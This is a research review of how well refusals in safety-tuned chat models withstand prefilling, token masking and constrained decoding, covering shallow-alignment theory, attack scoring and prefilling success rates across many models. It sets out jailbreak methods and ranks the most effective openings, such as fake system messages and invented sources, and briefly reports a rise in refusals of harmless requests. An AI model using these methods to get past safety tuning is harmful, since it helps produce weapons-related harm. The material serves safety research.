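# How well refusals in safety-tuned chat models withstand forced changes to their output

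## What does it mean to force a chat model off its preferred words?

A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to answer messages. After general training, developers usually add safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, meaning that it declines and gives no substantive help. Most tests of safety tuning send the model a harmful request and examine the answer, letting the model choose every word. In forced deviation, someone intervenes while the model is writing, so that it emits words it would not have chosen or has to continue from them. For example, they might write the first sentence of the answer or ban the words that usually open a refusal. Attackers do this to get harmful answers, and researchers do it to find out how much interference a refusal withstands.

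### How a chat model writes

Even after chat training, a language model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat template converts the list of messages in a conversation into a single sequence, adding control tokens that mark where the instructions, the user's message and the model's answer begin. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens the model's answer. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

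At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, give the usual form, where z is a token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

A low temperature widens the lead of the top token, and a high one narrows it. Here is how that works out for an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens:

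| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| B | 3 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| C | 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 9.0% |

Greedy choice takes the top token every time, so it always gives A. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at T = 1 it gives B about one time in nine. Most chat services sample, so the same harmful request can get a refusal on one try and something else on the next.

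The chosen token then joins the sequence, and the model computes the next set of scores from everything so far. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the next token as P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the request and y_<t stands for all the earlier tokens of the answer. The expression does not include who picked the earlier tokens, and all forced deviation depends on this. If an outsider supplies the first ten, the model computes the eleventh just as it would if it had produced them itself.

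Surprisal and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence help describe how far a model has moved from its own preferences. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. At T = 1 in the table, A has about 0.2 bits and B about 3.1. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference in surprisal between a forced token and the preferred one "injected surprisal". KL divergence compares two whole distributions. It is the average number of bits by which the surprisal of tokens drawn from the first distribution is higher under the second than under the first. If the first gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping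 the two distributions gives a different value, 0.74 bits.

### Four kinds of forcing

Prefilling means writing the opening of the model's answer and letting the model continue it. This is technically simple. Hugging Face's library has a built-in option that omits the tokens that normally close a message, so the model continues a half-written answer as its own unfinished turn. The option also has ordinary uses, such as starting an answer in the right data format.

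Token masking means setting the probability of chosen tokens to zero at a given step. The software replaces their logits with minus infinity before the softmax, and the remaining probabilities scale up to sum to one. The tester can choose the banned tokens by meaning, as in *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (2024), an early paper on suppressing the tokens that typically open a refusal. The tester can also ban whatever the model ranks highest, regardless of meaning.

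One can also pick a lower-ranked token directly, such as the model's second or fifth choice. Under greedy decoding, this is the same as masking every token ranked above it. At the start of each new word, Kamijo and colleagues' software masks the top few candidates and takes the highest-ranked one left. Under random sampling, the two methods differ because a model with some tokens masked still draws at random from the rest.

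Constrained decoding forces a model's output into a format, which may be a fixed list of options, a pattern, a schema that names the required fields, or a full grammar. At each step the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and masks all the others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. A JSON object has to begin with an opening brace or bracket, so the software masks every other token at the first step. The model therefore cannot reply with an ordinary sentence of apology, whatever the request, although it could still decline inside one of the format's text fields.

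Dang and colleagues point out that enforcing a format by masking tokens at each step also distorts what the model writes. The unbiased method would let the model write freely many times and keep only the answers that fit the format. Step-by-step masking produces a different mix of answers because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model was to reach one. Where a format permits only one token, or one string of tokens, masking has the same effect as prefilling.

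### How this differs from an ordinary jailbreak

A jailbreak is any method of getting a safety-tuned model to give help it would normally refuse, and most well-known jailbreaks change only the prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each harmful request repeatedly with random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one version got a harmful answer. With up to 10,000 versions per request, this worked for 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of that year, compared with 0.6% when they sent each request once, unchanged. The model still sampled every token of those answers from its own probabilities. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the attack often succeeded because repeated attempts turned up an unlikely answer, not because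 the changed prompt made that answer likely.

Forced deviation can change a model's answer without changing the request. Zhang and colleagues describe a related distinction between the "data plane" (the prompt and the response) and the "control plane" (the rules that restrict the output's format). A filter that reads only prompts cannot detect pressure applied through the format rules.

Who can force a model's output depends on where the model runs. If the model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, anyone with suitable hardware can control how it generates text and use all four kinds of forcing. Companies often put separate filters around their hosted models, but someone running a model locally can switch such filters off, as Struppek and colleagues note. Safety tuning is then the main obstacle.

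Users of a hosted model get whatever controls the provider exposes through its programming interface (API), and these vary:

- Prefilling is available in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* as a beta feature, whereas on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), it can return an error.
- For masking, OpenAI documents a setting called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens that the user names. Values at the two ends should ban a token or force it.
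- Imposed formats are a standard product feature. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lets developers supply a JSON schema for the answer, though a safety refusal may still come back in place of output that fits the schema.

Picking words by rank is the hardest to do from outside the model, because it requires the model's ranking at each step. Kamijo and colleagues used open-weight models, whose scores they could read directly.

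When a hosted model refuses a request, the refusal may not come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues sent 520 plain harmful requests to GPT-4o and got harmful content from six. About 94% of the responses were short stock refusals, which they attribute to an external filter replacing the model's output. Only 25 were longer refusals, which they attribute to safety tuning. A test of forced deviation on such a service therefore measures the filter and the model together.

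### Scoring the answers

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. A common version counts a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that more attempts can raise this rate a good deal without any improvement in the attack. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which reaches about 60% at 90 attempts. Struppek and colleagues therefore matched the number of tries. They tested 23 styles of opening in five variants each, and for comparison sent every request 115 times without prefilling.

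A person or program then has to decide which answers are harmful. The cheapest method is to check them against a list of refusal phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the matcher counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of 30 phrases, has at least ten characters, and does not begin with an error message or a block from the provider. This method was free to run on about 215,000 responses, but it records a refusal when a model apologises and then complies, and a success when a model declines without using a listed phrase. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, rejected phrase matching for these reasons and required an answer to be both non-refusing and coherent.

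Success rates based on phrase matching can be very wrong. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. One attack translated the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translated the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

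They also asked Llama 2-7B the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack of any kind. Phrase matching found a success for every request, and the language-model judge found one for half of them. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%, close to the second judge. Some of what the phrase matcher had accepted was gibberish with words from the request in it. (The 42% is a reminder, too, that a single refusal from a model that samples at random is weak evidence of safety.)

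Phrase matching seems especially unsuitable for detecting refusals under forced deviation. If the test bans the tokens that open a stock refusal, the stock phrases will tend to disappear whether or not the model goes on to help, so the ban itself changes what phrase matching measures.

Language-model judges do better, but they need checking against human labels. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-turn jailbreaks, two doctoral students in cybersecurity and three candidate judges labelled the same 300 conversations. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, were 86%, 66% and 62%. The best judge still flagged about 12% of harmless conversations and missed about 15% of harmful ones. *ATTCK-R* puts the resulting error in the attack success rate at roughly 2.5 percentage points. With those two error rates,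 that holds only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If a model never gave a harmful answer, the same judge would still report a success rate of about 12%, which matters a lot for any claim that a defence has brought the rate close to zero.

Struppek and colleagues use two judges and, for their main results, count an answer only if both score it at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither judge sees the opening the attacker prefilled, so the scores reflect only what the model added.

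### Safe, harmful or incoherent

Forcing can also garble the text so badly that the model neither refuses a request nor helps with it. In one check on grade-school maths problems, Kamijo and colleagues masked the model's top two tokens. Google's Gemma-3-12B-it still solved 81% of the problems when they did this at the start of words, but only 1% when they did it in the middle of words, because the model could no longer spell the words in a sentence.

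Papers that score every answer as either a successful or a failed attack differ on how to count gibberish, so the same broken answer raises the attack success rate in one paper and lowers it in another. A phrase matcher counts gibberish as a successful attack. The judge in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a failed one, even when it contains no refusal phrase.

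Three categories avoid the problem. *Who's asking?* (2024) had three human raters sort each answer as safe, harmful or non-informative, in an experiment that read the answer out of a model's earlier layers instead of its last one. Harmful answers became more common, and so did non-informative ones, which a two-way score would have hidden. The equivalent categories for forced deviation are:

- a safe answer, which is a refusal or some other coherent reply that gives no substantive help with the harmful request;
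- a harmful answer, which does give such help;
- incoherent text, which is too broken to count as either.

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests under the same forcing, so both have an attack success rate of 40%. The first model answers the other 60 requests safely, which means its safety tuning let it recover from the forcing more often than not. The second produces gibberish for the other 60, which doesn't show whether its refusals would have held.

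## Why do a few opening words decide whether a model refuses?

Safety-tuned models tend to open their refusals in the same few ways. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT started 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) counted these openings in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and argued that they largely determine whether a model refuses. In their view, safety tuning mainly changes which tokens a model picks at the start of an answer, and the rest of the refusal follows because language models tend to continue whatever they have begun. They called this "shallow safety alignment", and most later work on the subject builds on their paper.

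The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that safety tuning cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves the later tokens' probabilities unchanged. The whole answer then has probability zero, so the model never produces it unaided. But if someone supplies the first token, the model is as likely to produce the rest as it was before tuning.

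### The evidence for shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of an opening alone by prefilling untuned models' answers with refusal phrases. These models had general training but no chat or safety tuning. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, untuned Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, untuned Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
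| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned versions of the same models, with no prefilling, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Five words therefore brought the untuned models roughly level with them. (GPT-4 only had to decide whether an answer was harmful, so some of the "safe" answers may have been rambling text and not refusals.)

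So training *could* produce a safe-looking model by changing only the opening. To find out whether it had, the researchers compared tuned and untuned models token by token. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then fed these answers to both versions of each model and, at every position k, computed the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

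D_KL( π_tuned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_untuned(· | x, y_<k) )

The tuned and untuned versions of each model receive the same request and the same opening of a harmful answer, so any divergence between their next-token predictions comes from the tuning. In both Llama and Gemma, this divergence was far higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on, when the tuned model predicted the next token much as the untuned one did.

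Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the model's probabilities shifted most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that held the first five tokens close to their original probabilities and constrained later tokens only weakly. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty, so protecting five positions preserved nearly all of the refusals. This is better evidence than the divergence curve that the opening controls whether the model refuses, because the researchers intervened on the opening and measured the effect. However, the experiment only covers answers that the model starts by itself.

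Qi and colleagues, who published the paper in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, cautioned that shallow alignment does not explain every weakness of safety tuning. They also noted that jailbreaks had exploited the effect before it had a name.

Tuning also raises the probability of some tokens more than others. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the 50 tokens whose probability rises most between untuned and tuned Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over all positions in the tuned model's answers to harmful requests. Most of the top ones are ordinary words that could appear in any text. Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens at every step cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens the same way gave 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned model depends on these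 tokens, but they label the model in this test as they label the untuned version, and a 33.5% success rate on plain requests would fit an untuned model. If the model was untuned, the boost mostly repeats the finding that such a model refuses when pushed towards the words of a refusal, and we learn little about a tuned model from the ban.

### Why training might change only the opening

Qi and colleagues argue that training gives the model little or no practice at refusing after a harmful opening, which is the situation an attacker later creates. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written, and people do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model earns rewards for answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening,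 so training almost never penalises what would have come next.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look for the cause in the mathematics of training. They found the same early peak in a newer model: on HEx-PHI requests, the divergence between tuned and untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. Their argument runs as follows:

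1. Training minimises a loss that adds up one term per token, L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t). Each term produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would make the right token more likely.
2. An early token depends on little preceding text. A late one depends on a long context, and Bach and colleagues argue that its gradient gets diluted on the way through the model's attention computations.
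3. Early tokens also form part of the context for every later prediction. The parameters that shape them therefore receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own.
4. Safety training therefore transforms the model's early preferences and leaves the later ones half-changed. This is the "incomplete learning" of the title.
5. When the model generates text, a bad start feeds into every later prediction, and the later positions have had too little training to correct it.

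Steps 2 and 3 of the argument look weak. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every position through the same number of layers, and general training uses the same kind of loss to teach models to write long coherent texts. If tokens got too little gradient just because they came late, models should struggle to learn that too. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position, but plot divergence and token counts instead. The argument is meant to explain the fall from 1.8 to 0.5, so that fall can't also prove it.

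Their other measure is harder to interpret. They counted "base-favored tokens", meaning tokens to which the untuned model gives a higher probability than the tuned one does. With harmful requests and openings designed to bypass refusal, they found about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from position 15 onwards. With harmless requests the counts were about 30 and 25. Bach and colleagues take these tokens as signs of unfinished training. But a token that the untuned model favours is one whose probability tuning has *lowered*, and two identical models would have none at all. The count seems to measure how much tuning changed, much as KL divergence does. (The comparison also paired an untuned Llama 3.1 with a tuned Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.)

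A rival explanation is that training changes the opening words of a refusal most because they are the hardest to predict, not because they come first. For the standard loss, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the size is 0.9 at p = 0.1 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a refusal has begun, even an untuned model gives the rest of it high probability, so training on the rest changes little. They prove that when this is so, both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, concentrate their changes on the opening.

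The proof assumes that the untuned model gives later tokens a probability close to 1. When Lyu and colleagues measured this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. They present the measurement as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

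Still, the surprise explanation fits one measurement that Qi and colleagues did make. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Those first tokens would also be the most surprising ones for a model trained to open with a refusal. Because the surprising tokens were also the early ones, this experiment doesn't rule out a separate effect of position, but it isn't evidence for one either.

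Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, goes further and argues that shallow alignment follows from the usual training objective. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm at position t equals the covariance between h_t and ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t), the direction in which the parameters must move to make a token more likely. Training therefore moves probability between tokens only where the choice between them affects how harmful the answer will be. If one candidate for the first token leads to an expected harm of 0.9 and another to 0.1, the training signal is strong. If the model has already refused and every candidate leads to an expected harm of 0, there is no signal. Young calls the point after which the choice of token no longer affects expected harm the "harm horizon", and the gradient beyond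 it is exactly zero.

In practice, the opening rarely determines the outcome completely. For those cases, Young proves the weaker result that the gradient shrinks as the remaining choices matter less. The paper contains no experiments, but it makes Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF precise, because the expected harm is an average over answers that the model itself would write, and harmful openings become rare among those answers.

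The two explanations also call for different fixes. Extra training aimed at the neglected positions should be enough if the problem is incomplete learning. But if Young is right, more of the same training will not help, and developers have to change the objective so that it rewards recovering from a bad start.

### Is the early peak a fault?

The untuned models in the table usually finished a refusal once it had begun, so safety tuning did not need to change the later tokens of a refusal. On this reading, the early peak only marks the point where refusing and complying diverge. A more worrying reading is that tuning never taught the model to stop once it has started a harmful answer.

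Which reading applies depends on the text along which the divergence is measured. Along a refusal, both readings predict a low divergence at later positions, so finding one is not worrying. Along a harmful answer, the readings differ, because a robust model would still put much of its probability on breaking off twenty tokens in, and its divergence would be high there. Qi and colleagues measured along harmful answers, so their curve supports the more worrying reading. The 1.8-to-0.5 curve from Bach and colleagues comes from text generated with normal decoding, so both readings predict the drop wherever the model was writing a refusal.

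Some of the peak is also unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues' token counts fell from 30 to 25 on harmless requests. Chat tuning changes how models begin answers of every kind, and KL divergence does not distinguish a change in how they answer from a change in whether they help.

High divergence between tuned and untuned models late in an answer does not prove that the tuned model is safe. Young notes that a model uses the same parameters at every position, so changing them to fix the opening will also disturb later predictions. Young therefore predicts that tuned models will diverge from untuned ones at late positions but be hardly more likely to turn back from a harmful answer. To test this, Young proposes measuring the divergence at several depths in a harmful answer, along with the probability that the next token begins a recovery, such as an apology. If only the divergence is high,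 tuning has changed the wording without making the model safer.

Forcing a model's opening words gives more direct evidence. When Qi and colleagues prefilled tuned models with longer and longer stretches of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. That would not happen if the models' later tokens had needed no change from safety tuning. So in the chat models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, tuning seems to have changed too little beyond the opening words.

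One experiment suggests that tuning has some effect at later positions. Bach and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, at each step, lowered the logits of the base-favored tokens further, in proportion to how far tuning had already lowered them. With four tokens of each answer prefilled, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method amplifies changes made by tuning, so it would have had no effect if tuning had changed nothing after the fourth token. However, it changed the model a lot, with a divergence of 10.0 early in the answer and 6.0 later. The human raters counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the top score for harm, so incoherent answers would have counted as failed attacks. Scores on most standard ability tests barely changed, which suggests the model had not broken down altogether.

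### Does newer training still show the early peak?

Several papers from 2026 report training methods that move or flatten the peak. These papers show that the peak is avoidable, but because each measured its own method, they don't show that commercial models have lost it.

*SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to reason about safety. Divergence between the model before and after this training stayed high across token positions on safety data but very low on general data, which suggests that the training did not simply disturb everything. *SAVeR²* treats sustained divergence as a measure of deep alignment, but if Young is right, that measure is not enough without the probability of recovery.

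In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text can steer a whole answer, and they try to use this. They train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, then the reply. The change from training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, not at the first token. The decision also controls the reply. When the researchers forced the word for refusing, the reply was safe every time, even before this training.

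On five sets of multi-turn jailbreaks, the average share of safe answers from the Llama model rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one benchmark. These results support the view that a peak at the decision point is normal and even useful. Forcing remains a weakness, since anyone who controls the output could presumably write the decision too.

The most informative measurements for this question come from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with the original safeguards removed, and trained them to be safe again. They then took 200 unsafe answers and measured how far training had suppressed each token:

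δ(t) = log π_before(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_after(y_t | x, y_<t)

Unlike KL divergence, δ has a sign, so it shows whether training made the unsafe token more or less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO produced an average suppression of 3.3. With natural logarithms, that means a typical unsafe token kept about one twenty-seventh of its earlier probability. A version that presented training examples in order of difficulty and updated the reference model between stages reached 9.0, or about one eight-thousandth.

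Even ordinary DPO, then, can affect tokens well past the opening, which is evidence against any claim that standard training cannot. A likely reason is that DPO trains on complete unsafe answers from a dataset, so it lowers the probability of tokens deep inside those answers that the model would seldom reach by itself. Young's expected harm, by contrast, averages only over what the model would write.

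Deeper suppression was only loosely associated with better resistance to prefilling. Prefilling still succeeded on 34% to 60% of requests after standard DPO, depending on the model, and on 15% to 29% with the ordered examples. Making one harmful wording thousands of times less likely evidently does not guarantee a refusal, since the model can often produce the same content in other words.

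## How often do refusals survive when the answer is started for the model?

Prefilling has bypassed refusals in most open-weight chat models since at least 2023, but published success rates range from about 20% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how many openings the researchers tried, what the openings said, and how they scored answers that began to help and then refused.

### Early tests

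*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies. It tested two kinds of opening on the chat models Llama-2 and Vicuna, using 485 of the 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set. The simple kind agreed to help and repeated the request. The longer kind also began the requested content and broke off mid-sentence, on the theory that a model is less likely to refuse from that point. An untuned Llama-2-7B wrote each of the longer openings in about a second.

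One of the researchers read the answers from Llama-2-7B and judged 0.4% harmful without prefilling, 35.3% with the simple opening and 90.9% with the longer one. An answer counted as harmful even if the model backed out after giving some harmful content. Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful text, flagged only 66.2% of the answers with the longer opening. It missed about a third of the harmful answers, and Vega and colleagues attribute this to it giving too much weight to apologies. On the two Vicuna models, whose tuning was weaker, Llama Guard classified about 85% of answers as harmful even with the simple opening.

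Later researchers made the openings more elaborate. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reviews this work and reports that one group started with harmless text and steered the story towards harmful content, while another jailbroke the whole Claude family by combining prefilling with a random search over additions to the prompt. Most of these studies covered only a few models and a few openings, so when a model resisted, they could not show whether it was robust or would have failed with a different opening.

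### Fifty models and 115 openings

Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published the largest study so far in February 2026. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, 37 tuned as chat or reasoning models and 13 untuned. The requests came from ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

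For each request, they prepared 115 openings, five for each of 23 "strategies". A version of Google's Gemma 3 modified not to refuse wrote the openings for 20 of the strategies, and simple programs produced the other three by scrambling or disguising text. The comparison without prefilling used the same number of tries.

The study reports two success rates. Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy a obtains a harmful answer to request r, and 0 if none does. With N requests:

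best-strategy rate = max over a of [ (1/N) Σ_r S(r, a) ]

any-strategy rate = (1/N) Σ_r [ max over a of S(r, a) ]

For the best-strategy rate, the attacker must use the same strategy on every request, which allows five tries per request. For the any-strategy rate, the attacker can use whichever strategy works on each request, which allows 115 tries per request. Suppose there are ten requests, strategy A works on the first six, and strategy B works on the fifth to the ninth. The best-strategy rate is then 60%, and the any-strategy rate is 90%.

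Because the any-strategy rate allows repeated attempts, it can only rise as the attacker adds openings, and the judges' mistakes can raise it too. If they wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200 at random, 115 tries would produce at least one false success for 44% of the requests. This doesn't seem to have happened with plain refusals. Without prefilling, Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, answered all 179 requests 115 times, for a total of about 20,600 answers, and only one request was counted as a success. But prefilling produces many more answers that mix help with refusal, and those are harder to judge.

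Struppek and colleagues also reported a best-strategy rate for the comparison without prefilling, even though it involves no strategies. They split the 115 answers into 23 groups of five and used the group with the most successes, so this rate slightly overstates how often plain requests succeed.

### Results by model

These are the results on ClearHarm for some of the larger or better-known models, counting only answers that both judges scored as harmful:

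| Model | Five tries, no prefilling | Best strategy | 115 tries, no prefilling | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
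| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning prefilled | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

The effect of prefilling is clearest for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Repeating each request 115 times without prefilling barely helped, but prefilling got a harmful answer to every request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the any-strategy rate is weak evidence of prefilling's effect, because repetition alone succeeded on 93.3% of the requests.

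When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis gave the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test, it refused more than 93% of them. They tried each request once, with greedy decoding. This doesn't conflict with the result from Struppek and colleagues, who used different requests and sampled the model's answers.

The 13 untuned models are a useful control, though the paper hardly discusses them. With the best strategy, untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 88.3% of the requests and the tuned version to 93.3%. At 405 billion parameters, the figures were 89.9% and 91.1%. The tuned models may have scored slightly higher because they are better at giving useful answers. Safety tuning gave these Llama models no measurable protection once the answer began with an effective opening, which is close to the extreme case of shallow alignment described earlier.

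### Does size help?

Struppek and colleagues conclude that larger models resist prefilling no better than smaller ones. They base this on the any-strategy rate, which is so close to 100% in most model families that it could hardly have shown a benefit from size. The best-strategy rate is less close to 100%, but an answer has to be useful to count as harmful, so a very small model can look safe because it is incompetent. Among the untuned Llama models, which have no refusals to overcome, the best-strategy rate climbs from 60.9% at 1 billion parameters to about 88% at 8 billion, then barely rises in larger models.

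A fair comparison for Llama therefore starts at about 8 billion parameters. From there up to 405 billion, the tuned models all score between 90% and 95%, so the conclusion holds for that family. Size did help when the answer wasn't started for the model, as the rate for five plain tries fell from 67.0% to 23.5% over the same range.

In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the any-strategy rate rose with model size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. The bigger models' greater ability could also explain part of the rise, since they write more useful answers when they comply.

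Vega and colleagues found in 2023 that the larger Llama-2 model resisted their longer openings better. These openings succeeded on 66.2% of requests to the 7B model and 51.1% of requests to the 13B model, as judged by Llama Guard. With the simple opening, the larger model did slightly worse, at 22.9% against roughly 20% for the smaller one. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because it covers only two model sizes and the two kinds of opening gave opposite results.

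### Which openings work

The wording of the opening mattered more than the size of the model. Struppek and colleagues averaged each strategy's success over six large models, again allowing five variants per request:

| Strategy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating a system message that approves the request | 73.7% |
| Citing an invented scholarly source | 67.5% |
| Announcing step-by-step instructions | 67.3% |
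| Agreeing to help and naming the request | 47.1% |
| Agreeing to help in general terms | 19.6% |

Openings that named the topic were consistently more effective than general ones. General promises of help may be weak because the model can still follow them with a refusal or an offer to help with something else. Openings that garbled the text by reversing words or breaking them up with punctuation also did badly. The ranking varied between models. For instance, switching language worked unusually well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

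How well a model or defence appears to withstand prefilling depends on which strategies the tester uses. A tester who used only general agreement would have reported an average attack success rate of about 20% on six models, but those models complied with 75% to 100% of requests when the attacker could use every strategy.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that formatting can make a large difference. They tried three openings that differed mainly in layout on three small models, using the first 100 AdvBench requests. On Qwen3-8B, the standard opening succeeded on 61% of the requests and a reformatted one on 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single opening reached 75% or 77% (the paper gives both figures), and the three together reached 90%. On Gemma-7B, the three together reached 22%, barely more than the best one alone. The researchers suspect that openings work poorly when they don't match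 a model's usual style. None of the three models starts its own answers the way the standard opening does, even when the request is harmless.

The Gemma result adds to the work of Struppek and colleagues, who tested 50 models but none from Google. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis read Gemma's answers, they saw that it often accepted the opening and then returned to a refusal, sometimes in text that no longer made much sense. All three models did this at times, Gemma most and Qwen least, but they did not count how often it happened. The result shows that at least one small model from 2024 could resist simple openings fairly well. Qwen refused the most requests without prefilling and gave way the most with it, so a high refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to robustness.

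The paper's new method, "sockpuppetting", combines prefilling with automated search. Older search-based attacks look for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to agree, and add it to the user's prompt. Sockpuppetting puts the string at the start of the model's answer instead. The strongest version did better than the best ordinary opening on Gemma (31% against 22%) but worse on Llama and Qwen. The search took about 119 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 7 hours for the whole experiment with ordinary openings.

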